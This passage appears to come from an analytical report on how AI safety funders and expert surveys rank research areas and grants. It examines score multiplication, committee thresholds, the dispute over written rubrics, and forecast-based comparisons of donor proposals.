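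O'Brien and colleagues state that they kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both statements. Two of the 15 fall short on tractability, the 11th with 3.86 and the 12th with 3.50. Two lower-ranked areas, "Transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols" (16th) and "Pluralistic value alignment" (19th), meet both cut-offs. Applying the rule as written would have replaced the first two areas with these and still given 15.

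A separate list covers nine areas that respondents thought important but hard. Access control and interface hardening (restricting who and what can reach a model's internal parameters) averaged 4.75 for importance, as high as the evaluations of deception, but 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th. Supply chain integrity, with 4.57 and 3.00, ranked 41st. Despite the low promise scores, O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10M over two to five years for security work of this kind. "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" appears on both this list and the list of most promising areas.

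They are also encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both statements. This is weak evidence. Each respondent rated about ten areas, in fields they had chosen because they knew them, so it would be surprising if many had found nothing there worth $10M.

### Value judgements in the wording

The survey treats all harms above the threshold for severe harm alike. A respondent who is confident that an area would help prevent an accident that kills 150 people answers 5, and so does one who is confident that a different area would help prevent human extinction. A funder who cares mainly about existential risk would want those two areas to get very different scores. Harms below the threshold are not counted, however many there are, unless respondents choose to add them together. If 100 deaths and a $10 billion loss are meant to be equally serious, the wording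 implies a value of $100 million per life.

The $10M budget and two-year limit define tractability for a particular kind of funder. Suppose a $100M programme would remove 50 units of risk, but its first $10M alone would achieve nothing. A rival project would remove 2 units for $10M. The large programme removes two and a half times as much risk per dollar, but a respondent who takes the survey's statement literally must disagree that $10M would bring significant progress on it. The two-year limit also counts against research that takes ten years to produce results, which is reasonable if the funder expects dangerous systems soon but hard to defend otherwise.

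O'Brien and colleagues disclose most of this. They print both statements in full, accept that any definition of the two terms affects the result, and say that their definitions put slow and expensive research at a disadvantage. The list of important but hard areas partly offsets that disadvantage. They also compare their harm threshold to the numerical safety goals that nuclear regulators use.

Of the 43 respondents who answered questions about their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy or governance. Many had presumably published in the areas they rated. O'Brien and colleagues list as a limitation that they could not check whether people favoured their own fields, because the survey was anonymous.

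### What multiplication requires

The usual model for a score like this one is the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness, in which the units cancel to leave good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, that the world spends $50M a year on it, and that 10% more money would solve another 2% of the problem. Importance is then 10 units of good per percentage point solved, tractability is 0.2 percentage points per 1% increase in funding, and neglectedness is a 2% increase in funding per extra $1M. The product is 10 × 0.2 × 2 = 4 units of good per extra $1M. A direct calculation gives the same result, since an extra $5M would solve 2% of the problem and do 20 units of good, or 4 units per $1M.

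The survey has no question about neglectedness, and in principle it doesn't need one. Its tractability statement is about a fixed extra sum, so a careful respondent would already allow for existing funding when judging what another $10M could do. Two ratios are then enough:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ extra $10M) = good done ÷ extra $10M

In the example, 10 units per percentage point times 4 percentage points per $10M is 40 units per $10M, the same answer as before.

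Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that an effect would be "significant", rather than estimating either ratio. Their answers therefore mix the size of the effect with their confidence in it. Someone who is sure that an area would reduce the risk by 5%, and who counts 5% as significant, answers 5. Someone who sees an even chance of cutting the risk by 80% might answer 3, although the expected reduction is eight times as large. The ratings are also ordinal, which means that a 4 shows more agreement than a 2 but can't be read as twice as much.

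The agreement scale also lacks a true zero, which multiplication requires. If every respondent strongly agreed that an area was important and strongly disagreed that $10M would help, the area would score 5 × 1 = 5 and rank above an area rated 2 on both statements, which would score 4.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) are more cautious about multiplication. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, they express risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but they call the equation notional and say the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Under that reading, researchers could use the equation to identify where to intervene, but not to rank their options.

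### How firm the order is

Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, the average would have been 4.5 and the promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.13, the same as cyber evaluations, which ranked fifth. Four people rated the area's tractability, so at least one of them did not rate its importance.

Rankings remain uncertain even with larger panels. The fourth-ranked area, oversight and monitoring of LLM agents, had nine raters, and O'Brien and colleagues list it among the five areas with the strongest consensus. The variances they report give its score a standard error of about 1.4, which is roughly how much the score would typically vary from one panel of nine to another. Its score was 19.7, and the scores of all the areas ranked second through eighth fall within 1.4 points of that.

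Renumbering the answers from 0 to 4 also changes the order. "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" falls from 17.5 to 10.00 (4 × 2.5), while "Evaluation methodology and metrics" falls from 17.4 to about 10.06 and moves ahead. This happens because subtracting 1 from both ratings lowers their product by one less than their sum. When two areas have similar products, the one with the more uneven ratings has the larger sum, so its score falls more.

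This does little damage, however. On the 0 to 4 scale, the top 11 areas stay in the same order, and the area on LLM reasoning only drops from 12th to 14th. Adding the two averages instead of multiplying them selects the same 15 areas, apart from a tie for last place. Moore and Baker's warning that products are sensitive to disagreement at the bottom of a scale hardly applies, because nearly all the ratings that matter lie between 3.5 and 5. Multiplying agreement ratings has no proper justification, but it had little effect on which areas ranked highest, and a few more respondents could have changed the result much more.

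Comparing areas from different categories is a bigger problem, because different people rated them. An area that averages 4.0 on both statements scores 16, enough for 19th place. If its raters had given it half a point more on each, it would have scored 20.25, enough for second place if nothing else changed. Comparisons within a category are safer. The few people who rated the top area's category gave two areas in it 5.00 for importance but gave only 2.33 to research on the limits of transformers, the design that most language models use, so they did not rate everything in their own field highly.

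The broad contrast is the survey's most reliable result. The evaluation and monitoring areas did well with several panels, including the largest ones, and all five areas with the strongest consensus are in the top 15. A funder could reasonably use the survey to decide which 20 or so areas to investigate first, but it is not precise enough to justify funding the fourth-ranked area instead of the ninth.

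### A security agenda with two rankings

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) scored its options differently. It was written by people at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, at the research organisation RAND, and at several other bodies. Interviews and a workshop produced 68 candidate projects for protecting AI systems and defending against attacks that use AI. The 14 people at the workshop rated each project's importance from 1 to 5, seven other experts rated how much effort it would take, and two researchers counted the efforts already under way on it.

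The five importance ratings did not keep their face value. Gekker and colleagues converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions of each level that participants had in front of them. A 5 is therefore worth ten 4s, whereas in the 2025 survey it is worth one and a quarter. On that survey's scale, one rating of 5 and one of 3 average the same as two 4s. On the converted scale, the first pair averages 50.5 and the second averages 10. Then comes a cost-effectiveness ratio:

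cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term stands for neglectedness. Gekker and colleagues have no information on how much each existing effort contributes, so they assume that a new project and the existing efforts share the benefit equally. A project that would join nine existing efforts therefore gets a tenth of the credit. Existing efforts count equally whatever their size, provided they are big enough to make substantial progress. Gekker and colleagues note that the count mostly misses confidential work.

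The table gives seven of the projects. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness recovers the bottom half of the fraction, which is in the last column.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | about 330 |
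| Confidential computing (hardware that protects data in use) | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,000 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | about 39 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 | about 14 |
| Hub of security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 4 |

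A deterrence strategy ranks first for importance, and the resource hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness. The published top-ten lists share only two areas, information sharing and the risk management framework. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most cost-effective areas are basic shared tools, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. The cost-effectiveness ranking mostly reflects how easy and uncrowded the projects are, because among the 20 projects with published scores, effort combined with existing work varies by a factor of several hundred, while importance varies by a factor of about five.

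Which list to use depends on the budget. If the hub costs little, a funder can pay for it and still have most of its money left, and the ratio doesn't show how a government should spend $500M. The 2025 survey is consistent with this, since confidential computing is also among its important but hard areas, scoring 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability.

Because the conversion of the ratings is so steep, both lists depend heavily on who gave a 5. The mean and standard deviation published for the resource hub fit only one set of twelve ratings: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The single 5 supplies 100 of the hub's 105 points. If that person had answered 4, the hub's average importance would be 1.25, its cost-effectiveness would be about 0.33, and it would leave the top ten. For the deterrence strategy, the published figures fit nine ratings, including four 5s. Changing one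 of those 5s to a 4 would move the strategy from first place to seventh among the separate projects. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, and they publish the standard deviations that make this check possible.

They also altered the lists after scoring. Auditing protocols ranked second in cost-effectiveness but are missing from the published list of the most cost-effective areas because they were already on the importance list. A note under the detailed table explains this, but the version in the summary has no note. According to the disclosure statement, Irregular sells red-teaming and auditing services, its staff helped design the method, and some recommendations could expand its market. Red-teaming specifications and auditing protocols are two of the three most cost-effective projects. RAND's reviewers had this disclosure when they assessed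 the method, which is better practice than usual, but it doesn't show how other designers would have set up the scoring.

### Two-year ratings in a faster field

The 2025 respondents judged what $10M could achieve by early 2027. How hard that is depends partly on how fast AI develops. The evaluation organisation METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's first dataset came out in March 2025, the month the survey closed, and according to METR (2026) it showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder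 tasks.

Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Respondents did not say what pace they assumed, but anyone who extended the trend at the time would have planned for much weaker models than those a two-year project started then must now deal with.

These multiples need some care, because equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which one more unit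 always means the same amount of improvement. A hundredfold longer horizon does not mean a hundred times the capability. However, the growth since March 2025 lies above the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The pace of growth also looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

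Faster AI progress could raise or lower a tractability rating. The same funding buys more research when models do much of the programming, but the results also go out of date sooner. An evaluation that was difficult for the models of 2025 may be trivial for those of 2027, so a project could meet the survey's test of "measurable advancements" and still be of little use by the time it ends.

The balance probably differs between areas. METR had models design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. This suggests that the evaluation research at the top of the 2025 ranking has gained less from AI assistance than, say, formal verification, which seeks mathematical proofs that a system meets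 a specification. Respondents gave formal verification 3.09 for tractability, and it ranked 54th. That rating may be one of the most out of date, though nobody has surveyed a comparable panel since.

The survey did not rank "Automated AI R&D evaluations", which test how well AI can carry out AI research, because it was among the 29 areas with too few ratings. The topic is of obvious current interest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up AI development at one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the central estimate as capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure in detail.

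O'Brien and colleagues expected their results to become outdated and proposed a survey that experts would update continuously. An easier first step would be to repeat only the tractability question. The importance statement specifies no deadline or research budget, so the importance ratings should stay valid longer.

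## Committee scores and the dispute over written criteria

Experts can rate whole research areas, but a fund has to judge individual applications, many from one person with a plan for the next few months. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants like these. According to its parent organisation, EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35M between 2017 and 2026, when its managers announced that they were closing it. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and grants rose from 34 to 263, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair.

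The Long-Term Future Fund used a committee score as its figure of merit. The fund explained in August 2023 that a lead assessor weighed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August.

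The managers raised the threshold when money was short relative to good applications. They estimated that $5M over six months would fund every application scoring at least about 2.5, and that $7.5M would fund every application scoring at least 2.0. A typical borderline applicant was a recent graduate of a leading university who showed some signs of commitment and wanted a stipend for research that the managers did not find compelling. Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the fund, put the median application of this kind a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0. The same applicant could therefore have received a grant in early 2022 but been refused a year later.

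### What the number leaves unstated

The scale has a true zero, unlike the agreement scale in the survey of research areas. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, an online exchange with the fund's managers, one of them explains that 0 means zero impact. A score of 3 carries little other information. It could mean a modest benefit that is nearly certain or a 5% chance of a very large one. It doesn't show which harms the manager had in mind, although managers differed on this, and some thought that with only $100,000 to spend, the fund should make no biosecurity grants at all. It also doesn't show how the manager allowed for cost, which matters when one applicant wants $2,500 and another $120,000.

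Averaging hides more. The table applies the three thresholds to some invented scores.

| Managers' scores | Average | Threshold 2.0 | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (lead assessor only) | 4.00 | funded | funded | funded |
| 4, 2, 2 | 2.67 | funded | funded | refused |
| 5, 1, 1 | 2.33 | funded | refused | refused |
| 5, 5, −1 | 3.00 | funded | funded | funded |

The lead assessor has the same opinion in the first two rows, but at a threshold of 2.9 the result depends on whether two colleagues take the time to add a score. In the last row, the fund pays for a project that one manager believes would do harm.

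The third row shows the effect of a ceiling on the scale. Suppose the enthusiast thinks the project is fifty times as valuable as a grant at the threshold, and her two colleagues think it is a fifth as valuable. The average of the three estimates is about 17 times the value of a threshold grant, yet the average score is too low to meet either of the later thresholds. The enthusiast may well be wrong, but EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little and an occasional one to make up for all the rest. A fund with that expectation should worry about a rule that caps scores at 5. One manager wanted to study past grants with widely differing scores to learn whether the fund should seek consensus or back anything that a single manager was excited about.

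The Long-Term Future Fund also acknowledged that its managers mainly scored applications on how likely they were to reach the threshold, and did not try to track expected cost-effectiveness. They scored clear cases less precisely. This is a reasonable form of triage, but it makes the scores a poor guide to anything except the yes-or-no decision. Nobody had a reason to check whether an application scored 4.5 was better than one scored 3.8, so the two may be in the wrong order.

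To show where the threshold lay, the fund published invented grants modelled on real ones. With $1M to spend over six months, it might pay $7,500 for a physics student to move into AI safety. With $5M, it might add $15,000 for translating a series of blog posts into Spanish, and with $10M, a $2,000 trip for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think especially important. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* later did the same for applications the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. A donor can learn from these examples what an extra dollar would buy, but not from an average score. The fund wrote the 2023 list for donors and discouraged applicants from adapting their proposals to it.

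### Six criteria without weights

Open Philanthropy (2024), a much larger funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave applicants criteria instead of a score. Its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance lists five criteria: a plausible theory of change (an account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk), the applicant's track record and strategic judgement, whether the applicant has identified the main risks, cost-effectiveness, and scale. Staff judge the short initial applications mainly on the first three, and most applicants at that stage get no feedback.

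The criteria have no weights. Coefficient Giving describes the list as non-exhaustive and says that it evaluates applications "holistically", meaning that staff form one overall judgement. Some of the criteria also have imprecise names. "Cost-effectiveness", for example, covers whether the budget is reasonable for the planned activities, including any burden on other people's time, so a well-costed project could meet it while doing very little good per dollar.

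Unlike a plain sum of points, however, an overall judgement can account for criteria that depend on one another. For example, Coefficient Giving says that named advisers are especially helpful when a project's leader has no research track record.

### Green-Lowe's case for points

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety legislation. Five institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, turned it down. In June 2025, when he could no longer pay his staff, he published a long criticism of how these funders choose what to support. He was an interested party, since they had rejected his group and he wanted funders to move money from research to political advocacy, which would have helped groups like his.

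Green-Lowe's argument starts from the lack of feedback. A funder that fights malaria can watch infection rates and learn which grants worked, but someone who funds AI governance may never find out whether a paper or campaign lowered the risk of catastrophe. Experience therefore does little to correct bad habits. Green-Lowe counted about four people with academic research backgrounds for every political advocate on the funders' teams. He thought that such teams would find research proposals more appealing, and that nothing in their procedures would reveal this preference.

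His remedy is a rubric, a written scoring sheet that lists the points available for each criterion and what an applicant must do to earn them. He expects most people who work for charities to be unwilling to favour a weak proposal if they have to state falsely in writing that it meets a standard.

Green-Lowe had spent five years at HomeBase, an organisation that ran competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 counties in the western United States. A programme that moved people into housing quickly could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Where no number was available, the rubric divided a quality into parts, each worth points, and independent judges decided which parts an applicant had satisfied. HomeBase averaged their ratings, ranked the applications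 and published the scores. Federal law required the procedure.

The points showed what the funder valued, and anyone who disagreed could object. Insuring every client, for example, earned three eighths as many points as keeping the pledge on apartments. Because another funder, a disability charity, wrote down its weights, Green-Lowe was able to criticise it for giving five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project is needed.

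He argues that applicants also benefit. He says that if he had known in 2023 how many meetings, media mentions or changes to bills the funders expected for $2M, he might have declined the work or organised it differently. In its refusal, Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but expressed doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" and lobbying record. It gave no scores and did not discuss several of the published criteria.

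Green-Lowe thinks a funder should add up the points and, if it still believes the total is wrong for a particular grant, overrule it and write down why. This answers the objection that no rubric can anticipate every good project. It also keeps some of the discretion he distrusts, although the written exceptions would at least show whether they all favoured the same kind of applicant.

A rubric might not have changed the decision on Green-Lowe's group, since the staff who doubted its political skill would presumably have scored it low on that criterion. Open Philanthropy also explained that donations to lobbying organisations get less favourable tax treatment, so money for them was especially scarce. In effect, such groups were competing for a second, smaller budget with a higher threshold. Publishing that threshold would have been useful to Green-Lowe even if every judgement about his group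 had stayed the same.

### The funders' objections

One grant maker told Green-Lowe that applicants would chase published targets. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people are rewarded for it. If a funder counts meetings with congressional staff, a group can hold hundreds of pointless ones. Suppose a well-prepared meeting takes 20 hours and produces 10 units of influence, while a token meeting takes 2 hours and produces 0.2. With 1,000 hours of staff time, a group can hold 50 well-prepared meetings and produce 500 units of influence. If it holds 500 token meetings instead, its score is ten times as high, but it produces only 100 units.

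Green-Lowe replies that the funder can add a criterion for the quality of meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total score reasonably approximates what it wants. He compares this to food safety inspections. A restaurant owner who has read the inspector's checklist will sweep the floor and throw out old food, which makes the kitchen safer.

The checklist works because sweeping the floor is the easiest way to have a clean floor. But even in Green-Lowe's own housing example, the easiest way to score well may be to promise less, unless another criterion rewards ambition. A programme that pledges 20 apartments and delivers 20 earns all 8 points. One that pledges 100 and delivers 80 would earn 6.4 if the points are proportional, though it houses four times as many people. Published targets are riskier still in AI governance, where, as Green-Lowe himself says of research papers, citations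 and similar counts are poor evidence of whether the work reduced any risk. The number of bills a group has edited may not be much better evidence.

Applicants can adapt to a funder even when its criteria are vague. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that being familiar with the outlook behind its AI grants will probably improve their chances, though it also says it expects many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. People already in the same circles as the staff know that outlook and can tailor their applications to it. Publishing more detailed criteria would let outsiders do the same.

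Another objection is that a fund may want assessors with different principles. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that it chose its people partly for their different principles, and so had no universal criteria. Green-Lowe answers that each of them could publish their own. He seems right, since a variety of principles is a reason not to use a single set of weights, but the fund could still write down several. Averaging the managers' scores also works against the fund's aim, because a project that makes sense only on one manager's view of the problem will usually be rejected once the others' scores are counted. Giving each manager part of the budget would let them fund some of these projects.

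The same manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. Many funders outside AI safety have them, as the homelessness competitions show, and some AI safety funders publish at least a list. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* lists five, including impact, tractability and neglectedness. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) starts its list with the effect on existential risk from AI, and says that most applicants will get no personal feedback.

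Staff time is a more serious difficulty. One of the fund's managers replied to Green-Lowe that very few competent people want to make grants full time. Part-time assessors take just as long to vet, do perhaps a quarter of the work and tend to leave sooner. Green-Lowe had calculated that Open Philanthropy could spend about $600,000 a year on designing and explaining rubrics, or 0.6% of the $100M or more it was giving for AI governance. This calculation is convincing for a funder of that size. The same share of the $9.1M that the Long-Term Future Fund gave in the year to March 2023 would have been about $55,000, or $62 for each of its 878 applications. That might pay for an hour of work per application, which is enough to fill in a short form but not to write careful explanations.

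Whether that hour is worthwhile depends on what it displaces. If an investigation takes 50 hours and written scoring adds two, a funder with too few staff will complete about 4% fewer grants. To break even, the scoring then has to make the average grant about 4% better, which is a modest requirement if the rubric changes any decisions at all. The required improvement is somewhat smaller if the unspent money can still do good the following year.

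The last objection is that nobody can estimate cost-effectiveness well enough. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing projects by how many one-in-a-million reductions in the probability of catastrophe they buy per dollar. He later told Green-Lowe that these estimates are so hard to get right that grant makers mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe replied that funders who can't estimate even the order of magnitude don't know enough to pick individual grants, and might as well support every plausible project in the best category.

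Grant makers may be good at choosing among research proposals and still have little basis for dividing the budget between research and advocacy, which is the decision that Green-Lowe most wanted to change. Suppose a grant maker believes that one interpretability project is twice as good as another, but is unsure by a factor of 1,000 how much such research lowers the risk. The unknown factor multiplies the value of both projects equally, so it cancels out when they are compared, and the grant maker can choose the better one with some confidence. It does not cancel out when a project is compared with a lobbying campaign, because the effect of lobbying depends on different unknowns.

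### How the funders choose in 2026

The dispute has not produced a points system at any of the main funders whose methods are public. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), set up by the Long-Term Future Fund's team, comes closest to combining the two approaches. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale from −5 to +5, with a threshold of 2.5 to 3, and also lists what its managers look for. They favour a clear theory of change and a good track record, and they consider how much more a project could achieve with extra money. They will accept a high risk of failure for a large possible benefit, and they give credit for what a grant might teach other funders. They try to screen out projects that could speed up dangerous AI development. But the fund does not say how these considerations combine into a score, so an applicant cannot tell whether a weak track record lowers the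 score by half a point or by three.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) attributes the Long-Term Future Fund's closure to the managers' other opportunities and the legal complications of unusual grants, and does not mention any fault in the scoring. The outgoing managers chose not to pass on the name because they thought the fund's track record came mostly from particular people's judgement. This means that after nine years they had no method to hand over that would have let a new team make the same decisions.

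The announcement conflicts with Green-Lowe's view of who should make grants. He wanted funders to hire experienced staff from mainstream philanthropy. The fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, on the theory that full-time grant makers rarely understand any area deeply enough to spot a promising idea that others overlook. About $2.8M of the fund's remaining money will go to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mainly through a new platform that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's allocation method. The other roughly $0.9M will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

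EA Funds is giving the successor a full-time team and has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants, assess their impact and explain some of its choices. It has not announced a rubric. Donors should learn more than they used to. Applicants will see the reasoning behind successful applications, but EA Funds does not say in its plans whether it will explain refusals, which were the subject of Green-Lowe's complaint.

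Coefficient Giving has moved further from open competition. It closed its governance call on January 25, 2026, so that staff could look for gaps in the field and find people to fill them. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), its AI staff expect about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main donor alone. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30M in grants in the first year. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work.

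In the comments on the recruitment post, the writer Scott Alexander asked why good organisations still lacked money, and he got a fuller answer than most applicants do. Some organisations wanted to depend less on Coefficient Giving, some were waiting for staff to review them, and others could use more money productively but not above its bar for return on investment, which the reply did not specify. A rubric for applicants matters less when staff start projects themselves, because they make the important choice of which gaps to fill before anyone applies.

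*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announces a new funding round that takes openness much further by inviting people to review applications in public. A commenter asked whether this would lead to better decisions or only more transparent ones, since reviewers might copy the first opinions they read or defer to well-known names. The organisers had considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others, but decided against it for that round.

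### Disclosure and accuracy

Much of what Green-Lowe wanted was disclosure. Publishing criteria, thresholds and reasons would help applicants plan and let outsiders challenge a funder's values, even if every decision stayed the same. For example, he reports that a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the Center for AI Policy mixed up unreliable AI products with the danger of human extinction. How much a campaign may talk about lesser harms is a value judgement as well as a question of tactics. If the fund had written down its position beforehand, an applicant could have responded to it.

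His claim that rubrics limit bias is about accuracy, and it does not depend on publishing them. A fund could score every application on written criteria and keep the score sheets private. Applicants would then have no point values to aim for, so Goodhart's law is an objection to publishing a rubric much more than to using one. The arguments about staff time and the difficulty of estimation apply whether or not the rubric is published.

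Disclosing a score also achieves little if the score has little influence on the decision. In Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, an evaluator of animal charities reports that its "Impact Potential" scores had played a minimal role in its final grant decisions. An applicant who planned around those scores would have been misled. The evaluator was revising them because they accounted poorly for the scale of projects and risked combining the inputs in a way that obscured what mattered.

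The best evidence that rubrics improve accuracy comes from Dawes's comparisons, in which simple sums of ratings did better than experts, including a graduate admissions committee. Judging hundreds of similar requests for small stipends is a lot like graduate admissions, but not much like deciding whether to spend millions on a new lobbying organisation, where there are few comparable cases and the relevant variables are themselves in dispute. The case for using points is therefore probably stronger for the grants the Long-Term Future Fund made than for the one Green-Lowe was refused.

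The evidence on the funds themselves is only indirect. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the Long-Term Future Fund to donors as a top-rated fund. The reviewers acknowledged that they had conflicts of interest and limited access to information, the latter partly because the fund had not set itself up for outside evaluation. In a better test, people would use written criteria to score a few hundred old applications they had never seen. An independent panel could then judge how the projects turned out, and the funder could compare both its original scores and the new totals with the panel's verdicts. Even this test would cover only projects that were funded by someone, since nobody can observe what the others would have achieved.

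## Ranking grants by forecasts, and how well evaluators judge

Probabilities can be checked against what happens, whereas a committee score of 3 doesn't imply anything observable. In 2026 FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasting software, used it to assess 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors on July 31. The software estimated how likely each project was to reach a particular outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the money requested, or all of it. It ran an average of 78 searches and read 39 pages per proposal, but nobody contacted the applicants.

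Every outcome follows the same template, in which someone outside the project commits significant resources to a publicly documented action that relies on the project's new work. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, a leading laboratory or government institute has to document its use of those tools in an official evaluation. Passing citations and attention on social media don't count. This uptake is a stand-in for impact, which is much harder to observe. FutureSearch left out projects that did not fit the template, including some that build community or raise public awareness.

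The software compared outcomes with and without a donation, which is different from measuring how often funded projects succeed. Donors pick promising projects, so funded projects would do better than unfunded ones even if the money achieved little. For example, a grant might raise a strong project's chance of success from 50% to 60% and a weak one's from 10% to 20%. If 80% of funded projects are strong and only 20% of unfunded ones are, 52% of funded projects succeed and 18% of the others do, a gap of 34 percentage points, although each grant raised the chance of success by only 10.

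The table shows 12 of the 18 forecasts. The chance with no grant accounts for the possibility that other donors step in. The last column is the gain from full funding divided by the full amount requested.

| Project | Outcome | Partial and full request | Chance with no, partial and full grant | Gain (points) | Gain per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians in G7 countries other than the US back its statements | $250k, $1M | 39%, 54%, 70% | 31 | 31 |
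| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil society groups join or cite its campaigns | $300k, $1.49M | 57%, 71%, 83% | 26 | 17 |
| Apart Research | Two unaffiliated safety groups build on or cite its research | $200k, $820k | 37%, 47%, 59% | 22 | 27 |
| Token taxes | An official government document cites its policy memo | $100k, $370k | 41%, 52%, 62% | 21 | 57 |
| AI Digest | Three citations by government bodies, national media or policy processes | $150k, $682k | 47%, 55%, 65% | 18 | 26 |
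| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on its research | $100k, $400k | 38%, 45%, 55% | 17 | 43 |
| Standalone world-models | A recognised safety group adopts its results | $50k, $200k | 21%, 29%, 34% | 13 | 65 |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt its research | $50k, $144k | 22%, 28%, 33% | 11 | 76 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its results | $20k, $50k | 16%, 20%, 26% | 10 | 200 |
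| Forethought | Two official policy documents act on its research | $500k, $2.9M | 12%, 15%, 21% | 9 | 3 |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $150k, $589k | 46%, 47%, 49% | 3 | 5 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $50k, $171k | 78%, 79%, 81% | 3 | 18 |

### Total gain, gain per dollar and worth

ControlAI ranks first by total gain, followed by Evitable and then Apart Research. By gain per dollar, ControlAI still ranks above the other two, but Apart moves ahead of Evitable. Among all 18 proposals, ControlAI ranks sixth per dollar, and AI Safety Camp, which asked for only $50,000, ranks first.

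Ratios for small requests are very sensitive to forecast errors. An error of one percentage point changes the camp's ratio by 20 points per $1M and ControlAI's by 1. The camp would rank below ControlAI only if its true gain were below about 1.6 points instead of the forecast 10, but an error that large is plausible in a forecast made from web searches.

The forecasts for partial funding show the first part of a grant gaining more per dollar than the rest in 17 of the 18 proposals. The exception is AI Safety Camp, where the rate is constant. ControlAI's first $250,000 gains 15 points, or 60 per $1M, while the remaining $750,000 gains 16 points, or about 21 per $1M. A donor with $1M who trusted the forecasts and valued every outcome equally would therefore spread the money across several proposals. Full grants to AI Safety Camp and Understanding Trust, plus partial grants to ControlAI, Token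 taxes, AI Digest, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the world-models project, would cost $844,000 and gain 70 points in total, compared with 31 points from giving ControlAI the whole $1M.

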